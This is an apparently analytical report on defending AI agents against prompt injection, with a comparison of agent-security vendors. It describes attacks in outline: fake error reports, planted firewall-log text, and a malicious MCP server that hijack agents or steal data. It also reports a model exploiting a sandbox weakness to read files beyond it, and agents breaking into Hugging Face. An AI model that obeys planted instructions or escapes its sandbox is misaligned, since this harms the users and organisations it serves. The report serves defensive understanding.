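Most other defences restrict what an agent can do or make it harder to fool, rather than predicting what it will do. A company can set up several of them without buying anything.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It is dependable because the service enforces the limit regardless of what the model has read. SC Media reports that in Tenet's attack through Cloudflare's firewall records, the agent had one connection for reading data and another for making changes. Without the second connection, the agent could only have suggested the attacker's "repair", but engineers would also have to make legitimate repairs by hand.

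Coding agents often have more access than anyone intended, because they can inherit whatever keys are loaded in the developer's command line. *Secure agent setup*, a free guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, explains how to avoid this by starting Claude Code in a clean environment, without the developer's keys to cloud accounts or GitHub.

A company has to know what its agents do before it can restrict them. In TechSpective, Sternberg advises mapping where agents operate, what data they access and how much of it comes from outside, then looking first at the tools that take in public data. Tenet sells software that does some of this mapping, but a company with a few agents could do it in a spreadsheet.

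A company can also block agents' outbound network connections except to addresses on an approved list. This would stop the attack with the fake error report, but coding agents constantly fetch packages and documentation, so somebody has to maintain the list.

Attackers can also steal data through an approved address. VentureBeat describes a test in which the security company PromptArmor planted a file in a folder used by Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent sent confidential data out through the address of Anthropic's own service, which the network restrictions allowed. Tenet found a similar flaw in Claude Desktop, where a planted document supplied an access token from the attacker's environment and the network gateway accepted it. To prevent such thefts, a gateway has to check whose account the data is going to as well as which address.

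### Asking a person first

If a person had to approve every command, as Tenet recommends, the developer who received the fake error report could refuse to run the unfamiliar program. But people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, though this doesn't prove that they've stopped reading, since most requests are legitimate.

Sometimes the approval step comes too early to help. In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated a malicious MCP server that offered a "random fact of the day", then changed its description to make the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) points out that the attack used a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. Asking the user to approve every message could expose the attack, but only if they checked the recipient and the full text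 each time.

Approving an agent's actions also requires expertise. A network engineer might recognise a suspicious change to DNS records, but an office worker probably wouldn't. VentureBeat quotes Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", as saying it isn't fair to tell users who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

Asking developers for approval less often helps. Apache Magpie's setup requires explicit approval for actions that other people will see, such as publishing code. It forbids some other actions outright and relies on a sandbox to contain the rest, so the developer gets a few questions that are worth reading.

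Another option is to have a model approve the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison (2026) discusses a test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode allowed an agent to start a malicious program. The agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked that command. One test doesn't show how often this happens, but Willison agrees with Rehberger that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is inside a sandbox.

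### Sandboxes

Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, with restricted network access and without the user's home folder or access keys. In Apache Magpie's setup, the sandbox stops commands from reading files outside the current project.

The agent still needs access to the project's files. Apache says the setup doesn't eliminate the risk of stolen credentials but "reduces it to the project tree", meaning the folder the agent is working in. If a developer has left a password in that folder, a hijacked agent can read it.

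A strict sandbox can also take a lot of work. NCC Group, a security consultancy, has published about twenty pages of settings for running Claude Code in the sandbox built into Macs. If the settings are too tight, ordinary programming tools stop working.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. More fundamentally, a sandbox on a laptop can't prevent changes the agent makes elsewhere through an approved service. In the Cloudflare attack, for example, the damage happens in Cloudflare's systems.

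### Training models to resist

Developers also train models on planted instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. If this training works, it barely makes the model less useful to the customer, and it now works very well on fixed sets of attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

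OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that OpenAI's model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the figures for the previous generation measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. The same applies to the new figures.

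OpenAI also used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and to test it. The model may therefore be better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting people who work differently. More training examples don't necessarily fix this, because a large collection may mostly repeat one attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

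Results are much worse against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned from 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for an earlier version of Shade and for a stronger one. The added safeguards are "probes" that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
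|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and risk being caught if they try 200 times. But someone attacking a popular coding agent can practise on their own copy, then send the most effective attack to many companies. Even with the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

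Every successful attack in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 hit an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products send some requests to Opus 4.8 when a filter flags possible hacking, which happened about 64% of the time in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is impressive, but the filter may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases. Rerouting requests also means that a customer who picks a model for its resistance to attacks may sometimes get a different one.

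### Does Tenet's success rate still hold?

Tenet reports that its attack succeeded nine times in ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that attackers succeeded against the same model in about 14% of single attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. The tests differ, so the two rates can't be compared precisely, but the gap suggests that Tenet's attack was unusually well suited to its target.

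Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which it replaced. Tenet's attack, with its wording unchanged, would therefore probably succeed less often against current models. Tenet could find out by running it again.

Attackers can change the wording, though. On 25 July 2026, two weeks before Tenet's talk, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote in a comment that Willison reposted that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Yet on 1 September, Anthropic published the 90.9% success rate against the same model in coding tasks. Both results can be right, because they come from different tasks and attackers. The 90% figure is out of date for current models, but a well-prepared attacker can still reach rates that high against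 at least one recent model when it has no extra safeguards.

*INFUSE* (2026), a study from outside the large developers, ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models and found that more capable models weren't automatically harder to hijack. The most effective single defence it tested was strengthening the agent's instructions, although the effect on useful work varied by model. So the warnings that failed in Tenet's tests may still be worth including, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

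### Keeping a stranger's text from choosing the action

Developers can also build an agent so that planted text has little influence over its actions, even if the text misleads the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a worker asks an agent to send the invoice in a supplier's latest email to the accounts department. CaMeL uses two models:

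1. The first model sees only the worker's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the invoice, send it to accounts.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the invoice, but it has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the company's rules before anything leaves the mailbox.

The first model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, so an instruction in the email to forward a contract has no effect on it. The attacker can still supply a false invoice, because the protection covers the agent's actions and doesn't check whether the information is true.

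CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and needed nearly three times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks is modest given that CaMeL provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

The loss may be larger when an agent can't plan its work in advance. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to read the error report and then decide what to do, so text from the report has to affect the plan. *ActGuard* (2026) makes this objection to CaMeL and similar systems, arguing that restricting an agent's tools too early may block something the agent legitimately needs later. The paper promotes a rival method, but its objection is sound and applies to the kind of work that Tenet attacked.

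Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (October 2025) is simpler and concerns the whole agent. Without supervision, an agent should do at most two of the following in one session:

- process text that outsiders may have written
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

The agent in the Cloudflare attack did all three. A company could have made it read-only, or had a separate agent, with no access to the logs, change the DNS records. The rule is easy to apply and needs no new technology, but an agent that does only two of the three isn't always safe. One that reads strangers' text and posts on a public website could embarrass a company without seeing any private data.

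Tenet's researchers reached much the same conclusion, telling Infosecurity Magazine that attacks are possible wherever an AI reads outside data it trusts and can act on that data. They also listed other combinations with this problem, such as Datadog with Kubernetes, a system that runs companies' software.

### Tenet's free settings

Tenet has published agent-jackstop, a free, open-source set of restrictions for Claude Code and Cursor. The next table shows what the tool does, according to SC Media, and how each part would probably affect Tenet's two main attacks.

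| Setting | Fake error report | Planted text in firewall records |
|---|---|---|
| Denies outbound network access by default | Stops the download of the attacker's program | Little help if the company lets the agent connect to Cloudflare |
| Requires approval for any command | Gives the developer a chance to refuse | Helps only if it also covers changes made through connected tools |
| Tells the agent to distrust what tools return | Similar warnings failed in Tenet's tests | Unreliable for the same reason |
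| Stops programs the agent starts from reading credentials | Protects keys if the attacker's program does run | Little help, because the agent already has the access it needs |

The settings therefore protect much better against the June attack than the August one. They don't make an agent's login read-only, which only the company can do, and they are written for two products. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker could leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, so a company should store the settings where the agent can't edit them.

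Most of Tenet's general recommendations can also be followed without buying anything. Denying network access, requiring approval and reviewing the tools an agent can use take staff time, but the controls are often already available. Tenet also recommends never letting data that an agent reads become an instruction it runs, which is harder. Systems like CaMeL aim for this, but no setting in an ordinary coding agent achieves it.

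Tenet replies that "sandboxes and prompt hardening are not enough", and that the real fix is to watch what an agent is about to do and stop it before it acts. Tenet is right that those two defences aren't enough, since a sandbox doesn't stop the Cloudflare attack and warnings don't reliably stop either attack. But a read-only login stops the Cloudflare attack completely, so a company doesn't necessarily need Tenet's kind of product.

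The case for Tenet's product is stronger when an agent has to read text from strangers and make important changes without supervision. Restricting the agent's permissions can't solve this problem without preventing it from doing part of its job. Meta's rule calls for supervision in such cases, by a person or some other reliable check. Tenet offers its product as that check, so the product's value depends on whether its predictions are reliable.

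### What official bodies advise

Official guidance generally assumes that some planted instructions will get through. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. It advised companies to limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. While an agent processes an outsider's email, for example, it should lose any access the outsider wouldn't have. If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC says, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

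In its 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model takes in untrusted text. Testing only with known attacks can greatly understate an agent's vulnerability. In an experiment NIST published in January 2025, the success rate against one agent rose from 11% to 81% when testers developed new attacks for the model behind it.

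OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The list has a separate entry for "excessive agency", which covers agents with too many tools, too much access or too much freedom to act alone. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

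This guidance supports Tenet's view that models can't protect themselves, but it recommends many steps companies can take before they consider buying prediction software. It makes whoever builds or deploys the agent responsible for most of that work, which some people would consider unfair.

### Whose problem is it?

When an agent follows instructions in a fake error report, three parties could have prevented it: the monitoring platform that delivered the report, the developer of the agent's model, and the company that gave the agent its access.

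The platforms say they can't fix the weakness at their end. Sternberg agrees that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent once the data leaves Sentry's servers. Forkast quotes Tenet as saying that the weakness lies in how agents handle what tools return, not in any single product.

That defence was stronger before the platforms began building connections for agents. A company that offers an MCP server knows agents will read the data, even if it doesn't know which agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet's Cloudflare attack worked on the setup Cloudflare recommends. The platforms could mark which parts of a record an outsider wrote and keep read access separate from write access, though they can't make planted text harmless.

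Tenet Security says the root of the problem is a limitation in the models that nobody can patch. The model developers partly accept this. Anthropic describes preventing prompt injection as one of its highest priorities, while OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Both have added protection outside the model. Anthropic has its probes and auto mode, and whenever customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI now monitors the session for signs that the model is misbehaving.

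Sternberg objects that model developers don't know enough about each customer's business. He told TechSpective that no single "constitution", or set of rules for a model, will suit every company. For example, sending a contract to an outside address is normal for a sales team but could be a leak for a team preparing a secret merger. A customer can explain some of this in the agent's instructions, but the developer can't anticipate it for every customer.

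The customer knows its business but can't inspect the model's reasoning directly or retrain most commercial models. Even so, the customer is often held responsible. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, who runs a company that sells an agent platform, as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." A seller benefits from saying that its customers are accountable, but regulators generally agree. EU rules, for example, keep banks fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they use outside technology providers.

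Sternberg compares this to the early days of cloud computing, when it took years to settle who was responsible for what. Under the resulting "shared responsibility" model, the cloud provider protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer protects its own data, accounts and settings. No such agreement exists for agents. Sternberg has a commercial interest in pointing to a gap that neither the platforms nor the model developers can fill, because it creates a market for security products, but the gap does exist.

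The comparison isn't perfect. A cloud customer who leaves a folder of files open to the public has chosen a setting that anyone can check. Nobody chooses to have an agent mistake an error report for an instruction, and the same agent may ignore the same report the next day. It would be hard to write a contract that assigns blame for such a mistake, but easier to write one that assigns particular duties, such as testing models against adaptive attackers, labelling text from outsiders and restricting logins.

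Responsibility is clearer when an agent harms an outsider and no attacker is involved. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it has since introduced stricter controls on its training and evaluations.

The history of the cloud also suggests that agreeing on who is responsible isn't enough. For years, customers accidentally exposed files stored with Amazon's cloud service, even though the rules made customers responsible for their access settings. In 2023 Amazon began blocking public access to new storage by default. Monitoring platforms could do something similar by making their connections for agents read-only until a customer asks for more access.

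## Who else sells protection for AI agents, and how does Tenet compare?

Tenet has many competitors, and several have raised far more money. Cisco, where Tenet's founders used to work, already provides most of what Tenet offers, except predicting an agent's actions while the agent is working.

### Bigger rounds and different checks

Ent Security launched with $100 million on 16 June 2026, the day before Tenet announced its $6 million, and Zenity has raised $125 million. Some rounds were closer to Tenet's size. The CyberWire lists $10 million in seed funding for General Analysis, another agent-security startup, and $5.1 million for Neuromorphic Labs, which secures AI systems in use. Tenet's round is therefore normal for a new company, but it would pay Tenet's eight people for only three years, assuming each costs $250,000 a year, and Tenet plans to hire.

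The table compares Tenet with three companies that announced funding in the same few months.

| Company | Funding | What the product checks | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ent Security | $100 million | What people and agents do on a computer | Before a risky action finishes |
| AIR Security | $50 million | The add-ons and MCP servers an agent can use | Probably before the agent uses them |
| Rein Security | $25 million, $35 million in total | Prompts, API calls and database access | While the agent works |
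| Tenet Security | $6 million | The agent's task, reasoning and actions | Before an action runs, based on its predicted result |

Ent's product is the most similar to Tenet's. According to *RiskIQ founders launch Ent Security with $100M to rethink endpoint defense* (Riley, 2026), it runs on each device, uses AI to judge what a person or an agent intends, and applies rules the customer wrote. Tenet says its product predicts the result of an action rather than judging intent. This difference would matter in the invented example of the malicious repair package, where the agent's intent is harmless, but only if Tenet's product could tell what the package does.

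Ent also watches for employees who leak data, so it can sell to companies that use few AI agents. Its founders sold their last company, RiskIQ, to Microsoft in 2021, which presumably helped them raise so much money.

AIR Security looks for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and supply-chain risks in the MCP servers, plugins and "skills" (packaged instructions for a particular task) that a company connects to its agents, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). This should catch a malicious MCP server, at least if AIR checks again when the server's description changes. It would be less effective against Tenet's fake error report, because that came through Sentry's genuine server.

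Rein Security's product runs alongside the agent as a separate program, called a "sidecar". Wheatley (2026) explains in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* that the product records each agent's normal behaviour as a baseline. An invoice agent that suddenly opened the payroll database would stand out, but the product might miss the attacker's DNS "repair" if the agent often repairs DNS records, since only the destination would be new.

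These descriptions mostly come from the sellers, and none of the funding shows that a product works. Ent says it already has large customers in hospitality, finance and defence, but like Tenet's customers, they are unnamed.

### Cisco AI Defense

Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense on 15 January 2025 to protect both the AI applications companies build and those their staff use. Much of it came from Robust Intelligence, a startup known for testing models with automated attacks and for an "AI firewall". Cisco (2024) had completed its purchase of the startup by 24 September 2024, though Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence gives an October date.

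The first version of Cisco's AI Defense focused mainly on models and applications. In February 2026 Cisco added protections for agents and their components, which it called the product's biggest expansion since launch. As of a mid-2026 update, AI Defense searches a company's code and cloud platforms for agents, lists the models, tools and skills each one depends on, and scans them for weaknesses. It then tests the agents with attacks and applies guardrails while they run.

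Cisco gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its customer-service agent to recommend shares. The bank describes its worry in ordinary language, and AI Defense plans an attack to test whether the agent can be persuaded to do so. The attack succeeds in two turns of conversation. The bank then asks for a rule against such advice, and an AI assistant asks about hypothetical cases and general financial guidance before it writes the guardrail.

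Each Cisco customer can write its own rules, which partly answers Sternberg's objection that no single set can suit every company. But this doesn't show that the guardrails can withstand a determined attacker.

Cisco is also getting better at attacking agents, which is Tenet's speciality. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Claude Mythos, one of the most capable hacking models, would help AI Defense plan its test attacks. Customers choose a target they have permission to test but can't use the model directly, and Cisco records who ordered the test.

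AI Defense is only part of what Cisco sells for agents. In March 2026, three months before Tenet's launch, Cisco (2026) announced several other products:

- Duo, its login service, can register each agent and link it to a responsible employee.
- Secure Access sends agents' tool requests through an MCP gateway and gives agents short-lived permissions for particular tasks.
- AI Defense: Explorer Edition lets developers sign up and test models and applications themselves.
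- The Agent Runtime SDK lets developers build policy checks into an agent's own code.
- DefenseClaw, which is open source, scans skills, verifies MCP servers and keeps an inventory of them.

Most of this is least privilege and advance testing, which the official guidance also recommends. The clearest difference is that Cisco says AI Defense simulates attacks before an agent goes into use, while Tenet says it simulates the agent's actions during real work.

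### Quarry's written rules

In October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry, free software that looks for harmful sequences of actions. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) calls it a rule language for attacks in which each step is harmless on its own. It is modelled on Snort and YARA, older tools that security teams use to write and share rules for recognising network attacks and malware.

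One rule, which Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes, works like this:

1. An agent opens a file of passwords or access keys. This is allowed, but the rule starts counting steps.
2. If the agent contacts an outside address within the next four steps, Quarry raises an alert.
3. If it doesn't, the count runs out and nothing happens.

Exact rules like this one can also use classifiers and language models, for example to detect suspicious instructions in messages or hidden in images. Quarry checks the rules for mistakes when it loads them, before it examines any agent.

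The password rule has obvious gaps. A patient attacker could tell the agent to do five harmless things first. The rule could also raise many false alarms, since agents often read an access key to use it with an outside service. A company would probably have to add a list of approved addresses. But a security team can see these problems by reading the rule, then fix them and test the new version on old logs, which a customer can't do with a prediction from a model.

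Quarry could also handle Tenet's Cloudflare attack if someone wrote a rule for it. The rule might flag any agent that reads blocked requests and then changes DNS records. It would also flag genuine repairs, but DNS changes are rare enough for a person to review them. Tenet's product has the advantage when nobody has anticipated the dangerous sequence.

Quarry reports which actions broke a rule but does not block anything itself. Other software can then issue a warning, block the agent or quarantine the action (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*). Cisco already uses Quarry in AI Defense and recommends that people check any AI-written rules before letting them block an agent.

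Antipov cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example of the problem. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco used the published timeline to identify where Quarry might have detected the attack, but that is easier when you already know how the attack went, and Cisco hasn't run Quarry on the real logs. Anyone can, however, download Quarry and measure how often it catches attacks and raises false alarms on a public benchmark.

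### Shirudo protects the machines

Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo on 23 November 2026. It is also open source, but it has a different purpose. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, describes it as a way to protect computers from attacks on software flaws that nobody has patched yet.

Shirudo grew out of Tetragon, a security project that uses a Linux kernel feature called eBPF. With eBPF, small, verified programs run inside the kernel, where they can observe an application and change what it can do without a restart. An AI agent can use Shirudo to test a temporary protection in monitoring mode, then enforce it within milliseconds. Cisco's Thomas Graf argues that defenders need this speed because attackers now exploit a growing number of flaws before anyone has disclosed them.

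Shirudo might help an organisation attacked by somebody else's agents, as Hugging Face was, whereas Tenet's product watches the customer's own agents. Shirudo wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, which doesn't exploit a software flaw on the customer's machine. The two products overlap mainly in monitoring the operating system, which companies can increasingly do for free.

### Who bought whom

Larger security companies have bought many of the startups that might have competed with Tenet. Most of the 2025 prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and several are estimates.

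| Year | Startup | Buyer | Reported price | What the startup offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Security for AI models |
| 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Control over companies' use of AI |
| 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Runtime guardrails for models and agents |
| 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
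| 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitoring of staff's AI use |
| 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Checks on what goes into and out of a model |
| 2025 | Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | Assessment of AI-related risks |
| 2026 | Koi | Palo Alto Networks | $400 million | Checks on AI tools and browser extensions |
| 2026 | Seraphic | CrowdStrike | About $400 million | Security inside the web browser |
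| 2026 | Astrix Security | Cisco | About $300–400 million | Discovery and control of agents |

The seven deals from 2025 total about $2.1 billion. Some prices are disputed. Software Strategies Blog (2026) puts Protect AI at about $500 million, though it also dates F5's purchase of CalypsoAI to January 2026, months after Forrester had listed the deal. For Astrix, SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Astrix Security to strengthen AI agent discovery and governance* (2026) repeats an earlier report of about $300 million, while Converge Digest's *Cisco to Acquire Astrix Security to Address AI Agent Identity Risks* (2026) gives about $400 million.

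The Astrix deal is the most relevant to Tenet. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Astrix's platform can automatically revoke a malicious agent's access, which sounds much like Tenet's "kill switch". The platform also lets administrators set security rules in advance, so developers can deploy new agents themselves. The day before news of the Astrix talks, Cisco agreed to buy Galileo, which sells a "hallucination firewall" for AI systems.

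Other buyers didn't disclose a price. Proofpoint bought Acuvity (CyberScoop, *Proofpoint acquires Acuvity to tackle the security risks of agentic AI*). Curry's (2026) *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* reports that Check Point bought Cyata and Palo Alto bought Portkey, which controls the connection between agents and their tools.

Forrester thinks the buyers wanted skilled staff and faster development, but above all wanted to avoid being the only big security company with nothing to say about AI. So a high price is weak evidence that a product works well, but it helps explain why investors fund companies like Tenet. Even Apex, the cheapest on the list, sold for more than 17 times what Tenet has raised.

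### Protection that comes with the agent

The companies that make agents also compete with Tenet. Anthropic's auto mode gives many Claude Code users some of what Tenet sells without an extra purchase.

OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests models and agents for weaknesses such as prompt injection. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026), OpenAI planned to add Promptfoo to Frontier, its platform for building and managing companies' agents, which is also meant to control which data each agent can access.

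Cloud providers also offer ways to block an agent's action before it happens. In December 2025 Amazon announced that its AgentCore platform would check agents' tool requests against a customer's written rules before passing them on. In September 2025 Microsoft began letting customers of Copilot Studio, its service for building agents, connect an outside security product that can approve or block an agent's planned action. A company like Tenet could in principle use such a connection to protect agents that run on Microsoft's servers, where it can't install a sensor.

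Agent makers can also see things an outside seller can't. Anthropic can inspect a model's internal activity and retrain the model when it finds a weakness. Tenet says it monitors a model's reasoning, but model developers often show customers only a summary. If the summary doesn't show that a planted instruction changed the agent's plan, Tenet has to infer this from the agent's actions.

Built-in protection usually covers only its maker's products, so a company that uses Claude Code, Cursor and a customer-service agent from a third supplier gets three sets of controls with different gaps. The company may also prefer not to rely on a developer's judgement of its own model.

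### Room for a small seller

Tenet's strongest selling point is its research. Eight people found ways to hijack agents through Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare, and that experience should help the team recognise new variations of these attacks. As a small company, Tenet can also change its product quickly, and it has no model of its own to defend.

Most of Tenet's rivals are also independent of model makers. Cisco's AI Defense works with agents from many developers and on all three major clouds, although some customers may wonder how freely Cisco would criticise OpenAI and Anthropic, which are its partners. Cisco has also moved fairly quickly, releasing Quarry about three months after the Hugging Face break-in.

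The larger companies' main advantage is their existing customers. A business that uses Duo for its logins can add agent identities to a system it knows. To buy from Tenet, it has to approve a new supplier and let that supplier's sensor read much of what its agents read. Otto, the editor-in-chief of CyberScoop, expects large sellers to bundle agent controls with the products companies use to protect their devices and cloud accounts. Forrester tells security chiefs that these features are coming to platforms they already have. If the extra cost is small, a bundled product can win customers even when a specialist's is better.

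Forrester also warns that combining an acquired product with the new owner's other software takes time, and advises customers to ask what works now. This delay gives startups an opening, though probably a short one. Tenet's most likely customers are companies with several kinds of agents doing important work unattended, for whom the platforms' controls aren't enough yet.

Nobody knows how many such companies there are. Gartner, a research firm, predicted in June 2025 that "guardian agents" would make up 10% to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. Tenet uses the same name for its sensor, but Gartner's category is much wider and includes software that reviews AI-written content. The forecast is also a share of a market whose future size is a guess. In the survey of large customers that Cisco cited in March, 85% were experimenting with agents and 5% had put them into production. The 5%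 figure has probably risen since, but it suggests many potential buyers didn't yet have much to protect.

If Tenet does well, a larger company may buy it. The new owner could then change the product, bundle it with something else or discontinue it. Anyone buying from Tenet now would be wise to ask for a contract that covers this. The risk is smaller with Quarry, because its open-source licence lets people keep using and changing the published code even if Cisco stops supporting it.

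### Attack research as advertising

Companies that sell protection for AI agents also publish much of the research on attacking those agents. Tenet published its agentjacking study eight days before launching. The launch coverage, including Riley's article, presented the attack as a reason for the product. Forever Security, Check Point and Cisco have similar incentives.

This probably affects how sellers present their findings more than whether the findings are true. An attack is fairly easy to check, because other researchers can repeat it and the affected company can say whether it works. Claims about how many companies are at risk, or that no existing defence helps, are much harder to check and more useful for selling, and they are the weakest parts of Tenet's research. Sellers also have little reason to stress cheap defences, although Tenet deserves credit for its free settings.

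The research also gets flaws fixed. In June 2025 Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider's email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed it after Aim reported it privately. About three months after Aim described the flaw, Cato Networks announced that it was buying Aim, so the research may well have helped Aim's owners too.

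Tenet's record is more mixed. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Desktop, but Sentry's filter stops only the wording from Tenet's tests.
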